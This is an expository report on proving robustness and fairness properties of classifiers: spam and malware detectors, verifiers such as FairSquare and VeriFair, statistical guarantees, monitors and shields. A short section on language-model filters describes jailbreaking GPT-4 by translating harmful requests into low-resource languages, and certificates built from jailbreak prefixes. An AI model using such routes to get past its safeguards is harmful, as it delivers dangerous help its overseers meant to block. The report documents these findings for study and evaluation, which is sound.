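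if no feature changes by more than ε standard deviations, then |*F*(*x*) − *F*(*x*′)| ≤ *c* × ε.

A spammer might, for example, slightly adjust the number of posts, links and followers together.

The protection these properties give depends on their constants. For spam accounts, the small-neighbourhood property used ε = 0.1 and *c* = 50, which allows the score to move by 5. An account that the model considers 99% likely to be spam scores about 4.6, so the property still allows tiny adjustments to clear it. The stability constant was 8, which by itself protects only accounts rated above 99.97%. Tighter limits reduce accuracy more. In a model with only the stability property, lowering the constant from 8 to 2 reduced the true positive rate from 86.0% to 83.3% and raised the false positive rate from 2.1% to 2.9%.

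### Searching for counterexamples and repairing the model

The 2021 models consist of if-then rules. One rule might state that if a website uses at most one web worker and no WebAssembly (a format for running fast code in a browser), the model adds −1.99 to the score. The final score is the sum over all rules whose conditions are true. Training repeats four steps:

1. A standard program adds a small decision tree to the model, and each path through the tree becomes a rule. At this stage the aim is accuracy, and the new rules may break the required properties.
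2. The verifier searches for a counterexample, which is a pair of inputs that violates a property. If none exists, the property is proved.
3. The training program turns each counterexample into a constraint on the rules. It then retrains the model on the data, subject to this constraint and all the earlier ones.
4. The verifier checks the repaired model. Once no counterexamples remain, the program adds another tree.

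The second step can cover infinitely many inputs because the rules only compare features with fixed cutoffs. Two websites on the same side of every cutoff get the same score, so the verifier has only a finite number of combinations to consider. It represents each condition by a variable that is 1 if true and 0 if false, with one set of variables for *x* and another for *x*′. It adds equations that hold only if the property fails, then passes everything to an integer programming solver, a program that finds whole-number solutions or shows that there are none.

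In the study's worked example, the verifier found that a WebAssembly site with one web worker scored higher than the same site with three. The two scores came from rules worth *R*₁ and *R*₂ respectively, so the new constraint was *R*₁ ≤ *R*₂. After retraining with this constraint, the model satisfied monotonicity. In a second example, the model violated stability because changing the share of an account's posts with links from 0.9 to 0.223 moved the account's score by 1.31, above the limit of 1. The model still violated stability after the first repair.

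The loop can also fail, because the constraints may contradict one another. In the experiments it found suitable models, but slowly. An ordinary model took about a minute to train, while the median training time for models with proved properties was 25 minutes on the smallest dataset, 29 hours on the middle one and three days on the largest.

### The cost in missed spam and false alarms

The table compares ordinary decision-tree models with models that have proved properties. Only the spam-account model satisfied all five at once.

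| Dataset | Examples | Properties enforced | True positive rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cryptojacking websites | 4,000 | Four together | 100%, unchanged | 0.3% to 3.2% |
| Twitter spam accounts | 40,000 | Five together | 87.0% to 81.6% | 2.3% to 2.4% |
| Spam links on Twitter | 422,672 | One per model, in four models | 99.0% to between 92.9% and 97.6% | 1.5% to between 2.8% and 5.4% |

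Chen and colleagues describe the impact on performance as modest. In spam account detection, this is fair for false alarms, but the share of spam accounts that the system misses rose from 13.0% to 18.4%, an increase of about 40%.

The cryptojacking result looks better than it is because half the websites in the dataset were malicious. If one site in a thousand were malicious, the tenfold rise in false positives would reduce precision from about 25% to 3%. This estimate is rough because the test included only about 600 harmless sites, and fewer than 20 of them account for the rise.

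These rates are ordinary measurements on test data, and distribution shift can worsen them while the properties still hold. Even a useless model that cleared every account would satisfy the properties. The proofs also take the attacker's costs as given. If followers became cheap to buy, the model would still satisfy the monotonicity property, but the property would no longer force spammers to spend much.

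### What newer methods can verify

Both of those studies are several years old, but *VAPD*, which proposes a newer PDF detector, reports that existing classifiers still struggle when attackers make minor modifications to malicious files. It reports 99.54% accuracy for its own detector, but accuracy doesn't prove that a detector can withstand an attacker who adapts to it.

Gimenez and colleagues' work on Windows malware comes closest to continuing the 2021 approach. They start with a list of transformations the attacker can make, such as adding sections to a program. Their detector is robust if a flagged program stays flagged after any number of these transformations, in any order. Two conditions guarantee this: no transformation on the list can lower any feature's value, and the detector's score never falls when a feature's value rises. The number of sections meets the first condition because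 the attacker can easily add sections but not easily remove them. The proportion of a particular character in the program's text fails it because adding other text lowers that proportion.

Gimenez and colleagues also prove a converse, that any robust detector can be rewritten as a transformation of the features followed by a monotonic score. In principle, then, requiring monotonicity need not reduce accuracy. However, their proof builds the transformation from an existing robust detector, so it doesn't give engineers a method for finding a good transformation.

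In practice, requiring monotonicity greatly reduced detection. The researchers selected 40 features that are hard for an attacker to lower without the program's source code. They measured detection by the probability that a random malicious program scores higher than a random harmless one, which would be 50% with guessing. Requiring monotonicity reduced this probability from 89.9% to 69.0% for a neural network and from 92.3% to 76.2% for a set of decision trees. The unrestricted network on the same 40 features also withstood every attack in the experiment, so an operator who chose the monotonic network would lose about 21 percentage points in return for protection against attacks that the experiment did not include. A second design, which learned from 1,033 examples of attacks, scored 93.0% and resisted 96% of attacks, but the researchers state that it is not certifiably robust.

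*Towards Certified Malware Detection* (Giri, Nicolazzo and colleagues, 2026) takes a statistical approach. The system makes 50 randomly altered copies of a program's features, classifies each copy and takes a majority vote. It then uses the size of the majority to calculate a radius within which, with 99.9% confidence, no change to the features should reverse the verdict. In the paper's example, 90 votes out of 100 give a radius of 0.23. The guarantee is local, since each program has its own radius.

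The certificate may be invalid because its formula for the radius comes from earlier work on images, in which every feature receives random noise. Giri and colleagues blank out a fifth of the feature groups and add noise to only a tenth of the remaining features, so about 72% of copies leave any given feature untouched. Suppose a model flags programs when one feature reaches a cutoff. A program exactly at the cutoff could receive a clear majority of votes and a positive radius, yet the smallest reduction in that feature would reverse most of the votes. The experiments are also weak evidence of protection against real attacks. The rewriting tool barely affected the ordinary detector, which still caught 99.80% of the rewritten malware. Large differences appeared only after the researchers added artificial noise to the features.

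General-purpose verifiers for neural networks have improved more clearly. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) reports that the previous best method for its kind of global robustness could handle 15 neurons, and that its own handles networks 500 neurons wide with up to 561 inputs. These networks approach the size of some security models, though the PDF classifier had 3,514 inputs. The paper also found that even networks that seem secure could fail to meet the original definition, which concerns inputs the model classifies with confidence, so it proposes a weaker one.

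A proof's reliability also depends on the program that produces it. Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, show that earlier certifiers could be tricked into approving results that were not robust. They wrote a new certifier and proved its code correct. These advances make individual proofs larger and more trustworthy, but none enforces as many different properties on a security classifier as the 2021 study did.

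### The resemblance to individual fairness

Individual fairness, which requires similar decisions for similar people, has almost the same form as stability. The two can be written side by side:

- Individual fairness: the difference between the decisions on *x* and *y* ≤ *d*(*x*, *y*).
- Stability for several features: |*F*(*x*) − *F*(*x*′)| ≤ *c* × the number of low-cost features that differ.

Both limit how much the output can change for a given distance between the inputs, which is called a Lipschitz condition. The flip test, which requires that changing only a person's sex or ethnicity barely changes the output, is the stability formula with a protected attribute as the feature. The 2021 training loop accepts any property that puts linear limits on the scores of related inputs, so an operator could use it to enforce the flip test on a spam detector's scores.

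In security, the distance represents what an attacker can change with little money or effort, and forum prices, file formats and attackers' tools provide evidence about that. If a designer wrongly assumes that a feature is hard to change, someone can demonstrate the mistake by changing it easily. For fairness, no comparable demonstration can settle whether two bank applicants who connect from different countries are similar, because people may agree on every fact about the applicants and still disagree about which differences should count.

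Security distances also involve some judgement. The stability constant of 8 and the 98% threshold for high confidence do not follow from the price survey. For cryptojacking, Chen and colleagues required every feature to be stable because the dataset was small, not because of attackers' costs. These choices also affect honest people. Under the rule for account age, the classifier can never rate a new user as less suspicious than an otherwise identical long-standing one, so making a classifier more robust can make it less fair.

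The five global properties need no record of who was guilty and no assumptions about the population, and a security team can choose the distance without anyone's permission. This helps to explain why researchers prove them. Individual fairness needs no record of guilt either, but somebody has to justify the distance to the people it affects. Convenience for the verifier also matters. The PDF researchers rejected one established feature set partly because inserting pages could raise the page count almost without limit, which would have made the verifier's ranges too wide to be useful. A property may therefore have been proved mainly because its distance was easy to write down, and other properties may matter more to the people the system judges.

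### Explanation and appeal

Some requirements can't be written as a formula relating a model's inputs to its outputs. For example, anyone the system flags should get a useful explanation and a real chance to appeal. Parts of both requirements can still be specified.

A specification for explanations could require the notice to name at most three features and give values for them at which the system would have accepted the account. An inspector can check this by running the model again with those values. With a rule-based model, the notice could also list the rules that contributed to the score, and anyone with access to the model could check that those rules produce that score. Neither check shows that the explanation is useful. A notice saying that the account would have passed if it were two years older is accurate, but the customer can do nothing about it. To find out whether people understand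 the notices, the operator would have to ask a sample of recipients what they think went wrong and what they could correct.

An accurate explanation also helps spammers evade detection, since it shows them what to change. The high-confidence property reduces this risk for accounts that the model rates as very likely to be spam, because changing one low-cost feature can't reverse the classification. The property doesn't cover borderline cases, where innocent people may benefit most from an explanation.

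An appeal depends on staff and procedures outside the model. A specification can require a decision within ten days by someone who took no part in the original decision, has access to the evidence and can reverse the result. A reviewer could meet all these requirements and still reject every appeal. The operator could also test outcomes by mixing in cases known to have been decided wrongly and requiring reviewers to correct at least 90% of them. Even a reliable review does not help customers who do not know that a system flagged their account, or who cannot obtain the documents that would prove the flag wrong.

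## Proving that a given model is fair

The proofs about malware and spam classifiers establish limits on what an attacker can gain by altering a file or an account. Researchers have built similar verifiers for fairness. A verifier for group fairness must calculate probabilities over a population, while one for the flip test must compare pairs of records.

### A hiring program small enough to check by hand

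Albarghouthi, D'Antoni and colleagues (2017), in *Quantifying Program Bias*, introduced a verifier for group fairness called FairSquare. They illustrate it with a program that decides which job applicants to hire. Each applicant has a protected attribute, ethnicity, and two other features, the rank of their college (lower is better) and their years of experience. The program hires an applicant if

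college rank ≤ 5, or experience − college rank > −5.

The program never reads ethnicity, so it passes the flip test automatically. The specification compares groups, requiring the hiring rate for minority applicants to be more than 0.9 times the rate for other applicants.

Those rates depend on who applies, so FairSquare also needs a population model, a second small program that generates applicants at random. In the example, college rank follows a bell curve with a mean of 25 and a standard deviation of 10, and experience follows one with a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 5. About 16% of applicants belong to the minority, and the model adds 5 to their college rank, so they tend to come from lower-ranked colleges.

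FairSquare then works as follows:

1. It combines both programs into a logical formula that is true only for a certain kind of applicant, such as those who are outside the minority and get hired. Three numbers describe each applicant, so these applicants fill a region of three-dimensional space.
2. It searches for boxes that fit inside the region. The region has slanted sides, which make its probability hard to calculate, but in a box each number varies between fixed limits. The probability of a box is therefore three simple probabilities multiplied together.
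3. It adds up boxes that don't overlap, which gives a lower bound on the region's probability. Boxes outside the region give an upper bound in the same way.
4. It turns these bounds into bounds on the ratio of hiring rates, and keeps adding boxes until the whole range lies on one side of 0.9.

For instance, the program hires everyone with a college rank below 10 and more than 5 years of experience. Non-minority applicants in this box make up 84% × 6.7% × 84% = 4.7% of all applicants. A second box, with ranks from 10 to 15 and more than 10 years of experience, adds 3.9%, so at least 8.6% of all applicants are non-minority and hired. The program also rejects everyone with a rank above 25 and less than 20 years of experience. Non-minority applicants in that box make up 41% of all applicants, so at most 84% − 41% = 43% are non-minority and hired. More boxes would narrow the range towards the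 true figure, about 16%.

FairSquare proves that the program is unfair. The hiring rates, calculated directly from the bell curves, are 9.0% for the minority and 18.6% for everyone else, a ratio of 0.48. Albarghouthi and colleagues then repair the program by multiplying experience by five in the second condition, and FairSquare proves that the new version meets the specification. The ratio is now about 0.95, but the hiring rates have risen to 82% and 87%. The specification allows this, although an employer with few vacancies could not use the repaired program.

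### How the population model decides the verdict

The proof takes the population model as given. If minority applicants' colleges ranked half a place lower on average, instead of five places, the original program's ratio would be 0.94 and the program would be fair. If they ranked one place lower, the ratio would be 0.88 and the program would be unfair. Telling those two populations apart would take a survey of roughly 3,000 people in each group, because college ranks vary so much within each group.

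The same thing happened in FairSquare's main experiment. Albarghouthi and colleagues trained 11 small models on US census records to predict high or low income, and made two more by altering some of them to favour women. They checked all 13 against three population models fitted to the same data. The specification required women to receive favourable decisions at more than 0.85 times the rate for men.

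| Population model | Proved fair | Proved unfair | Not settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| All features independent | 11 | 0 | 2 |
| Features correlated | 5 | 6 | 2 |
| Features correlated, with one added constraint | 5 | 5 | 3 |

The first population model assumes that sex is unrelated to anything else in a record, so a program that ignores sex can't treat women worse on average. Once the population model included correlations, six of the programs that had been fair became unfair, including three decision trees that never read the applicant's sex.

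Whoever supplies the population model therefore has a lot of influence over the result. *Fairness as a Program Property* (2016) suggests that a government agency could publish one, based for example on census data, and that organizations would have to check their programs against it. That seems workable for hiring but harder for fraud detection, because no census describes the people who apply for accounts at a particular bank, and fraudsters choose the details they submit. A bank could still model its innocent applicants to compare false positive rates, but it would also have to model the fraudsters to compare true positive rates.

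### Sampling instead of exact calculation

FairSquare could not settle some problems within its 15-minute time limit, even though the largest neural network it was tested on had only 37 parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). In *Probabilistic Verification of Fairness Properties via Concentration*, Bastani, Zhang and Solar-Lezama (2018) replaced the boxes with sampling. Their tool, VeriFair, generates people from the population model, runs the classifier on them and counts the favourable decisions in each group.

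Suppose VeriFair has estimated the two hiring rates of the repaired program to within one percentage point. The minority rate is then between 81% and 83% and the other rate between 86% and 88%, so the ratio is at least 0.92 and the program passes. VeriFair keeps sampling until the range for the ratio lies entirely on one side of the limit. Checking repeatedly and stopping at the first clear result raises the chance of a wrong result, so VeriFair uses error margins that stay valid however often it checks.

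The user sets the acceptable chance of a wrong verdict, and Bastani and colleagues usually chose one in ten billion. Such a small chance requires surprisingly few extra samples, because the number needed grows only with the logarithm of its inverse. By a standard formula for a sample of fixed size, about 120,000 applicants from each group would be enough to estimate both rates to within one percentage point with that chance of error. Accepting a chance of one in 100,000 would still require about 65,000.

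VeriFair solved all 39 of FairSquare's problems in under 200 seconds each. It runs the classifier without analysing its internal structure, so it also works on much larger models. Bastani and colleagues tested it on a network with about 16 million parameters that decides whether a sketch shows a dog. Two other networks served as population models, one generating sketches of dogs as people in the United States draw them and the other as people elsewhere do. The specification required the classifier to recognize dogs drawn elsewhere at least 0.85 times as often as dogs drawn in the United States. The true ratio was about 0.59, so the classifier failed the specification. VeriFair took about ten minutes to return its result.

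The method is slow when a model only just passes or fails. With the limit set at 0.60, VeriFair needed 84 hours, and at 0.59 it had not finished after 96 hours. It also needs many more samples when flags are rare. If a bank's false positive rates are near 1%, showing that the lower rate is at least 0.8 times the higher requires margins of about 0.1 percentage points, even when the two rates are equal. The formula above then requires about 12 million innocent applicants in each group, and formulas designed for rare events still require roughly half a million. Few banks could collect data on that many applicants, though a population model can generate them.

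The one-in-ten-billion chance of error accounts only for unlucky sampling. If the population model is wrong, VeriFair can return a verdict that is almost certainly correct for the modeled population but false for the real one.

### Two copies of a neural network

A verifier can check the flip test without a population model by searching for a counterexample. It sets up two copies of the network, gives them the same unprotected features but different protected ones, and uses a solver to search for an input on which their verdicts differ. If the solver proves that no such input exists, the network passes.

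Ma, Xuan and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Fairness Repair for Deep Neural Networks*, give a network small enough to follow. It has a protected input *p* between 0 and 8, another input *u* between −1 and 1, and two hidden neurons:

- *h*₁ = *p* + 6*u*, or 0 if that is negative
- *h*₂ = *p* − 6*u*, or 0 if that is negative
- score = 1 − 0.1*h*₁ − 0.1*h*₂

The verdict is favourable when the score is at least 0. If two people both have *u* = 0, but one has *p* = 4 and the other has *p* = 8, their scores are 0.2 and −0.6. They get different verdicts, so the network fails.

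For larger networks, verifiers often calculate ranges, as the PDF malware verifier did. Here each hidden neuron has a value between 0 and 14, which puts the score between −1.8 and 1. The score's true minimum is only −0.6, because *h*₁ and *h*₂ cannot both reach 14 at once. When a calculated range includes zero, the verifier can split the inputs into smaller pieces and try again.

Ordinary training rarely produces a network that passes fairness verification. *Correct-By-Construction* (Zhang and Sun, 2025) cites results from Fairify, a verifier by Biswas and Rajan, on 25 classifiers that researchers commonly use in fairness tests. Fairify found counterexamples to fairness for 19 and could not determine whether the other six were fair.

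### Training a network that starts fair

Zhang and Sun try to avoid that difficulty by making the network fair before it learns anything. A network whose weights are all zero gives everyone the same answer, so it passes the flip test. But such a network can hardly learn, so they start from small random weights and use Fairify to check the result. During training, they randomly replace the protected attribute in some records, at a rate meant to cancel its influence on the weights.

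They tested the method on six datasets with between 1,000 and about 218,000 records, covering bank marketing, credit, census income, reoffending, health and law school results. The main network had five hidden layers with 124 neurons in total. Fairify proved all six starting networks fair, in 2 to 38 minutes each. After training, no test record got a different verdict when its protected attribute changed. With ordinary training, the share of records whose verdict stayed the same ranged from 26% for sex in the law school data to 97% for age in the census data. Average accuracy fell from 80.8% to 80.2%. The largest loss was on the reoffending data, from 72.5% to 67.8%.

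Zhang and Sun say that their method formally guarantees fairness and makes checking the trained network unnecessary, but their argument seems weaker than that. The central theorem shows only that each update preserves fairness on average over random replacements. The proof also assumes that each update is small enough for a straight-line approximation. A slight remaining influence of the protected attribute could still reverse the verdict for someone near the threshold, and the flip test allows no exceptions. Fairify checked only the starting networks, so the evidence about the trained ones comes from test records. The credit dataset supplied 200 of these, and even with no failures among them, the true failure rate could be as high as 1.5%.

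### Repairing a biased network

ProF, a method by Ma and colleagues, modifies a network that already discriminates. It takes 100 records and defines a neighbourhood around each, containing every version of the record with a different protected attribute. It first retrains the earlier layers so that the last layer receives more similar inputs for these versions. It then solves for the smallest change to the last layer that provably gives all records within a neighbourhood the same decision.

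In the small network above, the repair must keep the score from falling below zero. If both hidden neurons could reach 14 at the same time, their weights would have to shrink from 0.1 to 0.036. ProF also tracks how the neurons depend on the inputs, which shows that their sum never exceeds 19.6. It therefore only has to reduce the weights to 0.051, and a smaller change does less damage to accuracy.

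Ma and colleagues repaired networks from earlier verification studies, using census, credit, bank marketing and reoffending data. The table gives averages over nine combinations of dataset and protected attribute.

| Inputs whose verdict depends on the protected attribute | Before repair | After repair |
|---|---|---|
| The 100 records used for the repair | 9.22% | 0% |
| The whole dataset | 10.56% | 0.43% |
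| Random inputs | 4.79% | 0.33% |

Accuracy fell by 2.27 percentage points on average, and a repair took about 18 seconds. The proof covers only the neighbourhoods of the 100 repair records. Elsewhere the improvement was measured, not proved, and it varied. For race in the census data, 1.48% of records still failed, or about 720 people. Four programs that deliberately search for discriminatory inputs found far fewer in the repaired networks on average, but for race one of them still found 74% as many as before. Attackers search in this way too, so for security the results of such searches are more relevant than the rate among random inputs.

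### Rules that mark the unfair regions

In *Fairness Invariants*, Akash, Kumar and colleagues (2026) leave the model unchanged and look for the regions where it discriminates. Their tool, Remi, runs the model on many pairs of records that differ in the protected attribute and in anything that depends on it, and labels each pair fair or unfair. It then trains a decision tree to predict the label and turns the tree's branches into rules.

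In a test on FairSquare's hiring program, 2,250 of 30,000 generated applicants would have received a different decision if their ethnicity had been different. Remi produced 97 rules that covered 98% of these applicants. One rule picked out applicants with college ranks of about 15 to 17 and 12 to 15 years of experience, who were close enough to the cutoff for a change in college rank to alter the decision. The rules can serve as guardrails, which withhold the automatic decision and can pass the case to a person. Using them this way cut discriminatory decisions from 2,250 to 2.

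On 20 neural networks with 10 to 318 neurons, trained on census and bank marketing data, Remi's guardrails removed 40% to 70% of discriminatory decisions. Invariants in program verification are usually proved, but Remi learns its rules from samples, so the rules guarantee nothing about regions it has not explored. The guardrails also shift work to human reviewers, whose own decisions may be unfair.

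### No tests on security data

None of these verification, training and repair studies used a security dataset. The bank marketing data show whether a customer took out a savings product and have nothing to do with fraud. The reoffending data come closest, because they concern suspicion of wrongdoing.

Model size is probably not the obstacle, since researchers could train networks no larger than the ones above on the artificial bank applications of Jesus and colleagues, which have thirty features, including age. But a good result on census data might still mean little for fraud, because flags are so rare. Suppose a system flags only applicants who are over 50 and whose records show a certain pattern. If 2% of records show the pattern and half of those applicants are over 50, the system flags 1% of applicants. Every one of those flags depends on age, yet 98% of records pass the flip test.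 ProF's remaining failure rate of 0.43% would be nearly half the system's flag rate. For security systems, testers should report the share of flags that depend on the protected attribute.

### Language models as filters

Companies also use language models as security filters, either by training a model to refuse dangerous requests or by using a second model to screen messages. Proving that a whole language model is fair is not feasible. The largest network in Zhang and Sun's study had 8.4 million parameters, and no verifier checked it after training, while large language models have billions. The ranges that a verifier calculates also tend to widen with every layer, until they include both verdicts for almost any input.

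Fairness is also hard to specify for a model that reads messages, because a message has no field for ethnicity that an inspector could change. Dialect, language or a remark about the writer's life can all reveal the writer's ethnicity, and changing them may also change the meaning of the message.

Researchers have found unequal treatment through each of these routes. Sap, Card and colleagues (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, studied text classifiers that predate today's filters. The classifiers were up to twice as likely to label tweets in African American English offensive as other tweets. They learned this bias from human labels, and people who were told about the dialect were less likely to call such tweets offensive. Li, Chen and Saphra (2024), in *ChatGPT Doesn't Trust Chargers Fans*, gave GPT-3.5 short biographies of imaginary users before making a request.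 The model refused requests for censored or illegal information more often when the user was young, female or Asian American.

Language can also make a filter too lenient. In *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4*, Yong, Menghini and Bach (2023) translated harmful requests into languages with little training data, such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic. GPT-4 gave harmful help with 79% of the requests when an attacker could try several of these languages, compared with under 1% in English. Attackers can use this gap to get past the filter, and it leaves people who speak those languages with less protection. OpenAI has since replaced both GPT models, so these figures are weak evidence of how current filters behave.

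### Certificates for a stated set of prompts

*Certifying Counterfactual Bias in LLMs* (Chaudhary, Hu et al., 2024) offers a narrower guarantee, using sampling much as VeriFair does. The method starts with a set of prompts that differ only in the demographic group they mention, and defines a probability distribution over prefixes, which are pieces of text put in front of every prompt in the set. The prefixes may be random strings, mixtures of known jailbreaks (texts designed to defeat a model's safeguards), or slightly altered jailbreaks. For each sampled prefix, the model answers all the prompts, and a detector judges whether the answers show bias between the groups. The certificate gives lower and upper bounds on the probability of an unbiased set of answers, at a stated confidence level.

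Suppose an inspector draws 50 prefixes and finds no biased answers. By the usual exact formula, the probability of an unbiased answer is at least 92.9%, with 95% confidence, so as many as one draw in 14 could still produce bias. Lowering that limit to one in 1,000 would take about 3,700 draws with no biased answers. If five of the 50 draws produce bias, the 95% confidence interval for the probability of an unbiased answer is 78% to 97%.

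This calculation doesn't depend on the size of the model, so it works where whole-model proof fails. However, the certificate covers only the chosen prompts and prefixes. The distribution of prefixes plays the same role as FairSquare's population model, and real users may write quite differently. Attackers don't draw their prefixes at random either, and a jailbreak that is very rare in the distribution barely affects the certificate, even if it works every time. The detector can also misclassify answers, and the bounds then apply to its output instead of actual bias.

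An operator of a security filter would have to adapt the method to detect unequal refusals instead of biased answers. The detector could record whether the filter blocks a harmless request from one group but allows the same request from another. This is easier to automate than judging bias, but someone still has to decide which requests in two dialects count as the same.

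## Guarantees from samples, from monitoring and for outside auditors

Proof is infeasible for very large models, so guarantees about them usually come from samples, as the certificates for language models do. A typical guarantee is that, with 95% confidence, the gap between two groups' false positive rates is below some bound. The 95% describes the reliability of the testing method, not the share of people the system treats fairly. If testers repeated the test many times on fresh samples and calculated a bound each time, at most 5% of those bounds would be lower than the true gap.

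### How many innocent people a test needs

Suppose a bank sets its threshold so that it flags about 0.1% of innocent customers, and wants to measure that rate to within 0.05 percentage points. For a rate *p* measured on *n* independent cases, the usual margin of error at 95% confidence is

1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*).

A margin of 0.05 percentage points requires about 15,000 innocent cases. Only about 15 of them would be false positives, so the estimate depends on very few people.

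The bank needs 15,000 cases in each group it compares. The margin of error for the gap between two groups' rates is about 0.07 percentage points, wider than for either rate alone, because both estimates can be wrong. Even if both measured rates were exactly 0.1%, one group's true rate could be about twice the other's. To show that the lower rate is at least 0.8 times the higher, the bank would need roughly 110,000 innocent cases in each group.

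If the true error rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no errors in *n* independent cases is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*. A test that finds no errors therefore leaves any rate up to about 3/*n* possible, which statisticians call the rule of three. If a system flags none of 3,000 innocent customers, its rate of false flags could still be 0.1%. Finding no errors in two groups is also weak evidence about the ratio between their error rates. One group could have a rate of 0.001% and the other 0.05%, and a test of 3,000 people from the second group would still find no errors more than one time in five.

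These formulas assume independent cases, and repeated tests of the same people break that assumption. Suppose the 15,000 cases are ten transactions from each of 1,500 customers. Someone with unusual spending habits may set off the alarm again and again. Statisticians allow for this by dividing *n* by

1 + (*m* − 1)*r*,

where *m* is the number of tests per person and *r* is the correlation between results for the same person. With a correlation of 0.3, the 15,000 cases are worth about 4,000 independent ones, and the margin grows to 0.1 points, as large as the rate itself. If each person's results were always the same, the sample would be worth only 1,500 cases, and a clean test would leave rates up to 0.2% possible instead of 0.02%. By the same reasoning, the 3,914 police face searches that produced no false positives at the strictest threshold support a limit of about 0.08% if they were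 independent, but only about 0.75% if errors depended entirely on which of the 401 volunteers was in the photograph.

The usual margin is also an approximation, and it works badly when errors are few. Researchers who want a guarantee without approximation often use Hoeffding's inequality, which gives a margin of

√(ln(2/δ)/(2*n*)),

where δ is the permitted chance of a wrong result. It holds for any sample size and any rate, but it gains nothing from the rate being low. By this formula, the bank would need about 7.4 million innocent cases to reach a margin of 0.05 points. Exact formulas for rare events need far fewer, so the choice of formula can decide whether a guarantee is affordable.

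### An algorithm that may return no model

Developers usually test a model after they have finished it, when they have every reason to want it to pass. A Seldonian algorithm makes the test part of training and returns a model only if it passes. The name comes from Hari Seldon, a character in Isaac Asimov's fiction. Hoag, Kostas and colleagues, in *Seldonian Toolkit*, describe software that lets engineers train models this way:

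1. The user writes the constraint as an inequality and chooses δ. One example requires the shares of men and women who receive a favourable decision to differ by no more than 0.15. With δ = 0.001, the user asks for 99.9% confidence.
2. The program splits the data into two parts, the candidate data and the safety data.
3. It trains one model on the candidate data, aiming for both accuracy and a good chance of satisfying the constraint.
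4. It runs that model on the safety data and calculates a bound on the constraint, for instance with Hoeffding's inequality. If the bound satisfies the constraint, the program returns the model. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found".

The split matters because training fits a model to chance patterns in its data, so the model can look fairer on those data than it is. The safety data are not used in training, so they provide an independent check.

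Suppose the bank requires a gap in false positive rates of at most 0.5 points, with 95% confidence. The safety data contain 20,000 innocent customers from each group, and the candidate model flags 0.9% of one group and 0.8% of the other. The observed gap is 0.1 points, but Hoeffding's inequality adds a margin of about 2.1 points, so the program finds no solution. It would need about 550,000 innocent customers from each group to accept the same result. With the usual approximation, the upper bound on the gap would be below 0.3 points and the model would pass. The program may therefore reject a model that meets the requirement because the formula is cautious. It may also find no solution because the user's requirements contradict each other.

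Hoag and colleagues demonstrate the toolkit on artificial data about house prices, with a constraint that predictions be about equally accurate in two postal areas. Ordinary linear regression broke the constraint every time. The models that the Seldonian algorithm returned never broke it, but their predictions were less accurate. The algorithm returned no models until it had about 1,000 data points. Hoag and colleagues add that the loss of accuracy was often small in earlier work on real data. The demonstration is weak evidence about security, where errors are much rarer. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, a sample of 1,000 innocent customers would contain about one false positive.

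The guarantee covers new data only if they come from the same source as the safety data. Hoag and colleagues mention a later version for populations whose make-up changes, but fraudsters can also change what a fraudulent application looks like.

The guarantee also covers only one attempt. A developer who gets a refusal can adjust the settings and try again. Even with fresh safety data each time, 14 attempts at δ = 0.05 could let an unfair model through about half the time. An inspector who sees a certificate from such a program should ask how many attempts came before it.

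### Monitoring the stream of decisions

Once a system is in use, its decisions provide a growing sample. In *Monitoring of Static Fairness*, Henzinger, Karimi and colleagues (2025) built monitors, programs that read each decision as it happens and update an estimate of unfairness. A monitor needs no access to the model.

The user specifies what to estimate in a small formal language. Its building blocks are numbers and averages taken over short runs of consecutive events, which the user can add, multiply and divide. For the bank, demographic parity is

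ρ(flag | group 1) − ρ(flag | group 2),

where ρ(flag | group 1) is how often a flag follows an application from group 1. Dividing instead of subtracting gives the ratio. The language can also express differences in average salaries or credit scores, but not individual fairness.

The value of a formula is its long-run average over the sequence that actually occurs. Henzinger and colleagues explain this choice with two coins, one that lands heads 90% of the time and one that lands tails 90% of the time. If someone picks a coin at random and then tosses only that coin, heads and tails are equally likely beforehand, but every actual sequence is heavily biased. A bank that chose at random between a model biased against older applicants and one biased against younger applicants would likewise be unfair in practice, and a monitor could detect it.

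After each event, the monitor reports an interval around its estimate. When it can observe everything relevant, the margin after *t* applicants from each group is

σ × √(ln(2/δ)/(2*t*)),

where σ is the width of the range of possible values, which is 2 for a difference between two rates. This is Hoeffding's inequality again. If a bank flags 1.6% of one group and 3.2% of the other, the gap would stand out after roughly 29,000 applicants from each group. Measuring it to within 0.1 points would take about 7.4 million.

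With continuous monitoring, "95% confidence" can also mean two different things. The weaker guarantee is a 95% chance that the interval at one moment, chosen in advance, contains the true value, and the stronger is a 95% chance that every interval the monitor ever reports does. An operator who raises an alarm the first time the interval leaves the permitted range needs the stronger guarantee. Henzinger and colleagues prove that, even for a fair coin, a monitor that runs forever with only the weaker guarantee will eventually report a wrong interval. By their formulas, the stronger guarantee would widen the margin after a million applicants from each group from 0.27 points to about 0.64.

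The numbers become much worse when the monitor cannot observe facts that influence the decisions, such as credit scores. For this case, Henzinger and colleagues model the system as a partly hidden Markov chain, a random process in which the next state depends only on the present one. They assume that its probabilities never change and that it has already settled into its long-run pattern. They also need an upper limit on its mixing time, roughly the number of steps until the starting point stops mattering.

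In a simulated lending system with 171 hidden states, the safe limit on the mixing time was about 170,000 steps. To estimate the difference between two groups' approval rates to within ten percentage points, the monitor would have needed about a trillion observations. A simpler measure that avoided division needed about four billion. After some 700 million steps, the estimate had almost settled, but the guaranteed interval still covered every possible value. The number of observations required grows in proportion to the mixing limit. In a smaller example, a limit of 7.5 steps could replace one of 205, which cuts the required observations by a factor of about 27.

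A bank that retrained its model every month would break the assumption of constant probabilities each time. It could restart the monitor after each retraining, but few banks receive millions of applications from each group in a month. The monitor can immediately compare the shares of applicants flagged in each group, but to compare false positive rates, the bank would have to investigate at least a random sample of the people it refused and find out who was innocent.

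### Shields that change decisions

Unlike a monitor, which can only warn, a shield is a program that watches decisions and reverses some of them to keep a fairness measure within limits. *Energy Shields for Fairness* (Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner, 2026) explains the idea with two companies that bid equally for advertising slots, so each should receive about half. If the platform tolerates any share between 40% and 60%, a simple shield intervenes only when a decision would take a company's share outside that range. For example, if one company has received 40 of the first 100 slots, giving the next slot to its rival would reduce the company's share to 40/101, just under 40%, so the shield reverses that decision.

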